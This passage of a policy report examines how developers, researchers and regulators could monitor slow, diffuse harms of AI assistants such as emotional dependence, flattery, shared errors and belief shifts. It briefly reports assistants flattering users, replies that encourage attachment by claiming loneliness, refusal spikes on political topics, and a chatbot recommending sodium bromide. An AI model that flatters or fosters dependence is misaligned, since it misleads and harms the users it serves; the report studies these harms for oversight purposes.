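| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. A company that simply counted flags would report that 1.09% of users were dependent, about eleven times the true share. If it knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count. With f as the share of users flagged, the true share is

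(f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the corrected estimate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But the correction is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the company believed that specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, it would estimate 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If it believed 98.9%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 users who are not dependent, which is hard if staff cannot read conversations.

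Trends are also hard to detect. If the number of dependent users doubled, the share of users flagged would rise by only 8%, from 1.09% to 1.18%. New slang or a small change to the classifier could easily shift that share as much.

If OpenAI's published rates are raw counts of flagged users, its classifiers must raise far fewer false alarms than this one. Flagging only 0.15% of users implies a specificity of at least 99.85%, even if every flag was wrong. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its figures.

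The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does after flagging someone. In the example, the company wrongly flags about 11 people for every dependent user it finds. Suggesting a break would do those 11 people little harm, but suspending their accounts or alerting their parents could harm them a lot and might teach other users to hide their problems.

A second classifier with the same accuracy could help if its errors were independent of the first's. Counting only users flagged by both would leave 810 dependent users and about 100 others, so 89% of the flags would be right. The two classifiers would together miss 190 dependent users instead of 100. But language models share many errors. If the first misreads a scene from someone's novel as a confession, the second may too. A human reviewer's errors would be more independent, but the reviewer would have to read the conversation.

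Missed cases can be just as serious. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, used more than a dozen test accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT's version for teenagers. It reported that alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after parents link their account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

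### What a log leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would analyze only text. If a student who used to write every night stops, the log looks the same whether they made friends, switched to another company's assistant or became too depressed to type. The log also does not record how someone sleeps, whether they still see their family, or what they would have done without the assistant.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges this limit. People mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional, in 22% of about 38,000 conversations in which they asked what to do in their own lives. The others may have had support and not mentioned it. An earlier Anthropic study found that users seeking advice or company typically sounded more positive by the end of a conversation, but it could not measure their mood the next day.

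In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft look for eight AI behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, and propose doing this instead of trying to detect harm itself from text. They examine only the AI's replies. For example, an assistant might claim to have emotions, ask the user to stay because it would be lonely, or present itself as better than human friends.

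A classifier that needs little compute first picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. On replies labelled by a person, 86% of the flags were correct and the system found 76% of the examples, averaged across the behaviours. On a sample of WildChat conversations, it needed 97.1% fewer language-model checks than a system that checked every reply for every behaviour, so a company could afford to run it continuously. The 86% may not hold in ordinary use, because the test set deliberately included many examples of the behaviours, and flags are less reliable when a behaviour is rare.

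The researchers also examined 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average one to encourage it too. A developer could therefore look for runs of such replies instead of reacting to a single one. But Akpinar and colleagues stress that it will take separate studies that follow users to find out which patterns predict harm. Until those studies are done, their system provides only a proxy, like the flattery scores developers use before release.

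### What logs can show about each harm

Logs are most useful for detecting emotional dependence when they connect one person's conversations over time. A company can then see whether someone is talking to the model more, later at night or about fewer other topics, and whether they complain about message limits. Sharma and colleagues found users who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including asking whether to shower or eat first.

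To measure loss of diversity, a developer can use a vast number of replies to similar requests, which no outside researcher has. For example, it could calculate the mean pairwise distance between all the cover letters its model wrote in a month, and repeat this after each update. Like a test before release, this would miss applicants' own edits. Privacy thresholds remove the smallest groups, where rare ideas would appear, so a study that used only the published summaries would make users seem more alike than they are.

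A developer can also count how many people received the same mistake. If its model has been giving the wrong dose of a medicine, the company could search for everyone who asked about that medicine and warn them. But it first has to know that the dose is wrong, and a classifier based on the same model may miss the error. Faults of judgement can also reach many people. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found flattery in 9% of conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships, often because Claude sided with the user after hearing only their account of a quarrel.

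Logs are less useful for detecting errors that several institutions share. A company can see its own model's mistakes but not whether a rival's model rejected the same tenant. Studies of consumer chats may also miss use by institutions entirely. Anthropic's recent programme for outside researchers, for instance, excluded its business customers and companies that build Claude into their own software.

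Changes of belief are the hardest to detect in transcripts. Some users announce them, with phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", but a user who leans slightly more towards one side of a strike after reading a model's summary probably won't. A developer can measure which way its model's answers lean and how many people read them, but it can't tell from the transcripts whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Anthropic concedes this about its own study.

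### Privacy and linkage over time

To detect a delayed harm, a company has to connect what a user wrote in January with what the same user writes in June. Privacy protections often work by preventing that connection. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so someone who was slowly getting worse would appear in their data, at most, as a few unrelated and mostly ordinary chats. Ordinary Claude conversations are also available for only a limited time, so the researchers used rated ones to study trends.

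In its 2025 study, OpenAI chose a different compromise: it linked each classifier result to an internal user number but did not store the text for the study. This preserves trends but creates a new kind of sensitive record, a monthly score of how dependent an account's owner seems to be. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting such results, limiting access to them, deleting them when they are no longer needed and never using them to judge individual users.

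Anthropic tested its privacy protection for unlinked data by giving researchers at Imperial College London the summaries it planned to publish and two weeks to try to identify a user. They could not identify anyone. Part of the protection comes from drawing a new random sample for each study, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its assessment if it supported research that followed people over time.

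### The developer's interest in the result

A company that monitors its own product chooses what counts as a case, which figures to publish, and when to publish them. It may also have reasons to prefer low figures. OpenAI, for example, faces mental-health lawsuits that a court has coordinated into a single proceeding in California, and a high rate of dependence could help the people suing it.

The published figures may still be accurate, and some are unfavorable to the companies that released them. OpenAI reported that its heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, and Anthropic reported that people often like conversations that may mislead them. But outsiders cannot check the figures or find out what a company measured and decided not to publish.

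### Panels, linked surveys and outside auditors

A panel of consenting users would address the gap between what conversations show and what happens in users' lives. Researchers would link the users' conversations with regular questionnaires for a year or more. *Beyond Her* (2026) did this with AI companions, following changes over 14 days. It combined conversation logs, mood reports and three surveys with each person's initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

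People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and those with the most intimate or troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them. Nguyen and colleagues analysed companion chats donated through a survey of 303 users, of whom 167 agreed to share their conversations and 130 provided usable transcripts.

A random panel would also contain few serious cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 members would include about ten. Researchers could instead invite users whom a classifier had flagged. At the rates in the earlier example, about 83 of 1,000 flagged participants would be dependent, and interviews would show how often the flags were right. Measuring how many cases the classifier misses would be much harder. Only about one unflagged user in 9,900 is dependent, so a sample of 1,000 unflagged users would probably include no dependent users.

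Outside researchers can reduce the problem of the developer's conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a programme in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. The teams chose their own questions and could publish results that embarrassed the company. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved handing Claude a task that would affect other people or be hard to undo, a higher share than earlier research had suggested.

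The teams were not fully independent. Anthropic ran the analyses, made the final decision on what to share, and removed or edited summaries covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. The teams could not read conversations to check a surprising result, and none of the studies followed users over time. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive to run.

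An auditor with continuing access could fix the definition of a case in advance and publish the rate of cases every quarter, whatever the result. When the company improved its classifier, the auditor could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while, so that a change in method would not be mistaken for a change in users. But the company can withdraw this access at any time unless the law requires it.

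## Monitoring from outside: repeated probes, incident reports and public statistics

Researchers without access to a company's logs can still question its model, collect reports of harm and look for changes in public statistics. The main weakness of all three methods is that outsiders seldom know who used which system, or how much.

### Asking the same questions every week

Nobody can find out what ChatGPT would have said last month about a voter's eligibility for a primary election unless someone asked it then and kept the reply. For this reason, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for systems that put the same questions to many models every day or week and store the answers. If researchers later suspect that an assistant's answers affected election turnout, they will need such a record to investigate.

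Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of social topics every week. In August 2025, during attacks on Gaza, GPT-4.1 appeared to refuse more questions related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion. Its refusals returned to their usual level a week later. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect internal company decisions, but say they cannot prove this from the data.

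A model's answers can appear to change by chance, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a question half the time, a refusal rate measured from 20 attempts has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Tracking many topics also produces false alarms. With 300 topics and five models, researchers make 1,500 comparisons a week, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 75 changes even if no model had changed. Researchers therefore need to check a one-week rise in refusals with new questions before linking it to the news.

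Repeated probes also require many queries. Asking five models 300 questions 20 times each week produces 30,000 answers a week, or about 1.6 million a year, even with only one language and one wording per topic.

Probes can measure several suspected causes of these harms. Researchers could track how far a model's default summaries lean to one side, how often it flatters users, and how similar its answers to an open-ended request are from one month to the next. Probes are particularly useful for detecting shared errors, because researchers can ask rival models for the dose of a medicine and count how many give the same wrong answer.

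However, probes do not show who received an answer. A strongly slanted answer to a question that ten people ask may matter less than a slightly slanted answer to one that ten million people ask. Many assistants also keep information about their users, so a researcher's new account may get different answers from a regular user's. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) lists frequent model updates and the difficulty of simulating realistic users among the barriers to independent tests of health chatbots.

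Companies can also block researchers' accounts or sue them. Metaxa and Engler, like *Testing the Black Box*, recommend safe harbours, which are rules that protect researchers who test a product in good faith. Such rules would protect researchers' access to models but would not give them real users' conversations.

### How drug regulators use reports

In an incident report, a patient, doctor or relative describes how someone was harmed, and an agency looks for patterns across many reports. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines, to cover mental-health harms related to AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make a similar case for collecting reports about general-purpose AI.

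Drug regulators can find a warning sign without knowing how many people took a drug. They compare how large a share of each drug's reports concerns a particular effect. Suppose that an agency has received these reports:

| | Severe anxiety | Other effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Severe anxiety accounts for 3% of reports about the new drug and 0.5% of reports about the others. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

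(30 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 6.

A ratio of 6 is a reason to investigate further, for example by comparing the medical records of people who took the drug with those of similar people who did not. It does not mean that the drug makes severe anxiety six times as likely.

This method would work less well for chat assistants. A drug database covers thousands of products with different effects, whereas a few similar assistants would account for most reports about AI. If 20% of the reports about every assistant concerned emotional dependence, each would have a ratio of 1, even if all of them were causing it. The ratio could still reveal that one assistant was unusually harmful.

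Publicity can distort the ratio too. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reports about one assistant concern dependence, and a news story then prompts 100 more people to report it. The share rises from 20% to 27%, and the ratio from 1 to about 1.4, although the assistant has not changed. Publicity also affects reports about drugs, but collections of AI incidents rely on publicity more heavily. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the main AI incident databases are voluntary and hard to combine.

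Researchers would also have to agree on what to report. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reviewed studies of these products and found that no study had defined an adverse event for a chatbot and only two had formally monitored for adverse events.

### Whether the assistant caused the harm

The cause of a harm is sometimes clear. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. ChatGPT told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide, and he was later hospitalised with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. He took the bromide because of the advice, and it caused his symptoms, but his doctors could not see the conversation.

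Dependence and false beliefs leave no such trace. A doctor who suspects that a drug is harming a patient can stop it and see whether the patient recovers. Stopping use of an AI assistant is a less informative test because a dependent user may feel worse at first, as in withdrawal studies.

Many reports will also describe harms that only coincided with AI use. In the earlier example, 10 in every 100,000 people have a psychiatric crisis. At that rate, 120,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would have one regardless of AI. If 1% of those crises led to a report, an agency would receive 1,200 reports even if the assistant had caused none of them.

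Clinical records can describe individual cases better than news stories can. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of cases described as AI psychosis involved people having their first psychotic episode. This suggests that doctors should ask first-episode patients about chatbot use. But to show that these patients are at higher risk, researchers would also need to know how many of them used chatbots without such problems.

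### Why incident reports miss diffuse harms

A harm spread across many people may never produce a report. Applicants will not complain that their cover letter resembles 29 others if they have not read the others. Someone whose view of a strike has shifted by two points probably does not know it. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may notice but blame a new job.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works on AI measurement, acknowledges this problem in its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report cites researchers who ask how incident systems could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that even in medicine, complaints and reports of serious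 events are unlikely to be enough on their own.

Incident reports are still useful for severe and recognisable injuries. More people might report if doing so carried less legal risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to aviation, where safety reporting is separate from liability, and independent authorities investigate accidents.

### Counting exposure

To estimate risk from incident reports, researchers have to divide the number of reports by exposure, the amount of use that could have led to harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 psychiatric cases reported in the media, in which ChatGPT and Character.AI were named most often. This is weak evidence that they are more dangerous than other chatbots, because a widely used product will appear in more cases even if it is no riskier.

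The choice of exposure measure can reverse a comparison. Suppose service A has 1.2 billion users and 30 reports of a severe reaction, while service B has 20 million users and 6 reports.

| Measure | Service A | Service B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 6 | A fifth as many |
| Reports per million users | 0.025 | 0.3 | 12 times the rate |
| Average use per person per day | 5 minutes | 90 minutes | 18 times as long |
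| Reports per hour of use | – | – | Two-thirds of the rate |

The rate per user is the right one for a parent choosing a service for a teenager who will use it as much as its typical user does. To find out whether an hour with B is more harmful than an hour with A, a researcher needs the rate per hour. Comparing the services by either rate also assumes that their users are equally likely to report a reaction.

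Crash reports for driverless cars are more useful when mileage is also known. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that US reports do not include the miles each company's cars have driven, so a company may have more crashes simply because its cars drive more. Researchers who had Waymo's mileage could compare its crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with the rate for human drivers. They also had to match conditions such as location, because driving in a quiet suburb is safer than driving in a busy city.

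Lin and colleagues argue that developers should plan this measurement before release, because they may be unable to reconstruct exposure later. A chat service could record monthly totals of users and hours, broken down by age group, model version, main purpose and whether memory was switched on. These totals would contain no messages. If the company deletes its detailed records after a few months without keeping the totals, nobody can calculate the past exposure of people who become ill a year later.

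Researchers also need to measure the outcome before release. If they first survey a country about emotional dependence two years after assistants become common, they will know how many people are dependent but not how much the number has risen.

A company has a stake in what its exposure data show, as it does with its logs. Lin and colleagues recommend publishing the definitions and methods and letting independent researchers repeat the analysis where possible.

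### Public statistics

National surveys, hospital records and exam results include people who have never used AI, so these sources can reveal harms that spread to non-users, such as the loneliness of people whose chess club closed in the earlier example.

However, the effect on an average may be too small to detect. Suppose 10% of adults are severely lonely, 30% use an assistant for company, and this use raises their rate of severe loneliness by 2 percentage points. The national rate then rises by 0.6 points. If a survey interviews 10,000 different people each year, the 95% confidence interval for the change between two years is about ±0.8 points, so the survey could easily miss the rise. With 100,000 people each year, the margin is less than 0.3 points.

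A larger survey would still not show whether AI assistants had caused a rise in loneliness, since higher rents or more home working might also cause one. People often use several assistants, each of which changes several times a year, and hospital records seldom show which one a patient used. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislature, finds little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm at the population level. It attributes this partly to how new the technology is and how many other things influence people's lives.

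In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya recommend tracking indicators to identify emerging patterns, though they accept that researchers may not be able to attribute effects to a particular model. The indicators they list concern work, the environment and synthetic media. Loneliness, belief and diversity of opinion would need separate indicators.

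Some public statistics for monitoring these harms would be easy to create. Opinion surveys already record each respondent's answers, so researchers could publish the spread of opinion each year as well as the average. Health surveys could include questions about which AI assistants people use, how often and for what. Ordinary employment statistics are less useful for finding shared errors, because they do not show whether the same applicants are being rejected everywhere. To find that out, researchers would have to link applications across employers.

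Comparing regions can help separate the effects of AI from national trends, but regions with more AI use may also have younger residents or more office jobs. Even a careful comparison would usually measure the effects of AI assistants in general rather than those of a particular model.

### Obstacles to government monitoring

CAISI held three workshops with over 250 participants in 2025 and reviewed 87 publications on monitoring. Rao and colleagues group the obstacles that apply to most kinds of monitoring under five headings:

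- Methods. Monitors lack trusted standards, and a measure that works for one use may not suit another. Monitoring can also put privacy at risk.
- Visibility. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and customers may know little about how the model works.
- Speed. Products change faster than people can check them.
- Incentives. Companies face pressure to release products quickly and have little reason to publish incidents.
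- Resources. Computing and long-term tracking are expensive, and qualified staff are scarce.

User feedback is also unreliable. A workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to monitor because there may be no central service through which to count their users. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

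The report covers monitoring for large-scale effects but, to keep its scope manageable, leaves out measurements of society itself, such as economic trends. Solving the problems it describes would therefore help outsiders understand AI systems better, but would not by itself show how a population is changing.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link information on where organisations have installed models, how people use them, and what harms or other effects follow. For example, if companies with usage data reported that a few systems screen CVs for much of an industry, a government could check whether the same applicants are being rejected across that industry. It could also compare usage totals by region with local economic or health statistics.

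Collecting such data has precedents. Stein and colleagues note that the UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys. They also acknowledge obstacles, including user privacy, the cost of compliance and the risk of exposing commercially valuable information.

Williams and Scurrell propose a system closer to drug safety surveillance, run by evaluators who are financially independent of the companies they monitor. The evaluators would compare each age group with its own baseline, because long sessions might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents. They would report serious findings to regulators.

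Separate baselines could reveal a harm that a general average would hide. But the proposed rule for raising an alarm gives more weight to severity than to the number of cases, so one grave incident could trigger action when many milder ones would not. This makes sense for urgent injuries, but it could miss a small loss spread across millions of people. Detecting such diffuse harms would require a second rule based on the total change in a population.

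### What the law requires

Most legal reporting duties apply to discrete events. The table covers the main rules for general-purpose models in the EU and for frontier models and companion chatbots in California. The California rules are shown as enacted in 2025.

| Law or code | What companies have to do | Does it cover slow or diffuse harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents | The duty to assess risk can. Incident reports cover it only if it results in a listed harm, such as death or serious damage to someone's health |
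| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign the safety chapter monitor models after release and report incidents by set deadlines | Partly. Large-scale harmful manipulation is a named risk, but dependence and loss of diversity are not |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state | No. It concerns events such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury |
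| California's SB 243 | From July 2027, companion-chatbot operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols on suicidal thoughts | Only one sign of it. The report does not have to include the number of users or measure dependence |

The EU's rules are the broadest. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health and on society as a whole, which could cover dependence or widespread shifts in belief. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so a long series of conversations could count if it led to serious illness. However, someone would have to recognise that the conversations led to the illness. A fall in the variety of people's opinions would not produce an incident to report.

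The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Ziosi and colleagues note that it requires monitoring after release as part of risk analysis. One risk it names, harmful manipulation, covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. This is a better fit for a campaign that uses a chatbot to persuade voters than for an assistant whose ordinary summaries lean slightly to one side.

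Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act set further monitoring and incident-reporting duties for systems classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Ordinary chat assistants are generally outside this class. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the European Commission reviewed its lists of banned and high-risk uses and proposed no changes, but marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring.

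California's companion-chatbot law will produce yearly figures, but they will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be in greater distress, or it may have twice as many users or a classifier that recognises more of the people who need help. New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires reminders that the companion is not human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but no regular report to the state.

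Researchers' limited access to data is another gap. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that the AI Act and SB 53 rely mainly on companies' own assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers a legal route to public and private data from large online platforms. Belli helped found a research team at Twitter, which later ended academics' free access to its data, and warns that voluntary access to chatbot data could disappear the same way. Outside researchers need this access more for chatbots than for social media, because only the user and the company can see a private conversation.

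### The case for and against broader duties

Companies have little reason to look for slow and diffuse harms unless they are required to. A company that measures how dependent its users become may create evidence for a lawsuit, which gives an advantage to competitors that don't measure it and so have nothing to disclose. Requiring all companies to monitor these harms would remove that advantage. It would also establish a baseline before the next model is released, which no later investigation could recreate.

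Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small developers. Following thousands of people for a year costs far more than counting serious incidents. Stein and colleagues also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, but independent monitors need funding too. Requiring monitoring only above a certain number of users would spare small companies, but it would miss a small companion service that does unusual harm to each user.

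Linking a person's conversations over months raises greater privacy concerns than publishing monthly totals of users and hours, provided that each total covers enough people that no one can be identified.

False alarms would make it impractical to require reports of every suspected case. The classifier in the earlier example would flag about 13 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 12 million of them wrongly. Software could help sort the reports, but *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* cites specialists at the US drug regulator who say people still need to check such software's output before it informs regulatory decisions.

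These objections are much weaker against a duty to publish exposure totals and the results of a regular, independently designed survey. Companies already track user numbers and hours of use for business purposes. California could start by adding both figures, broken down by age group, to the annual report that companion chatbot operators already have to file.
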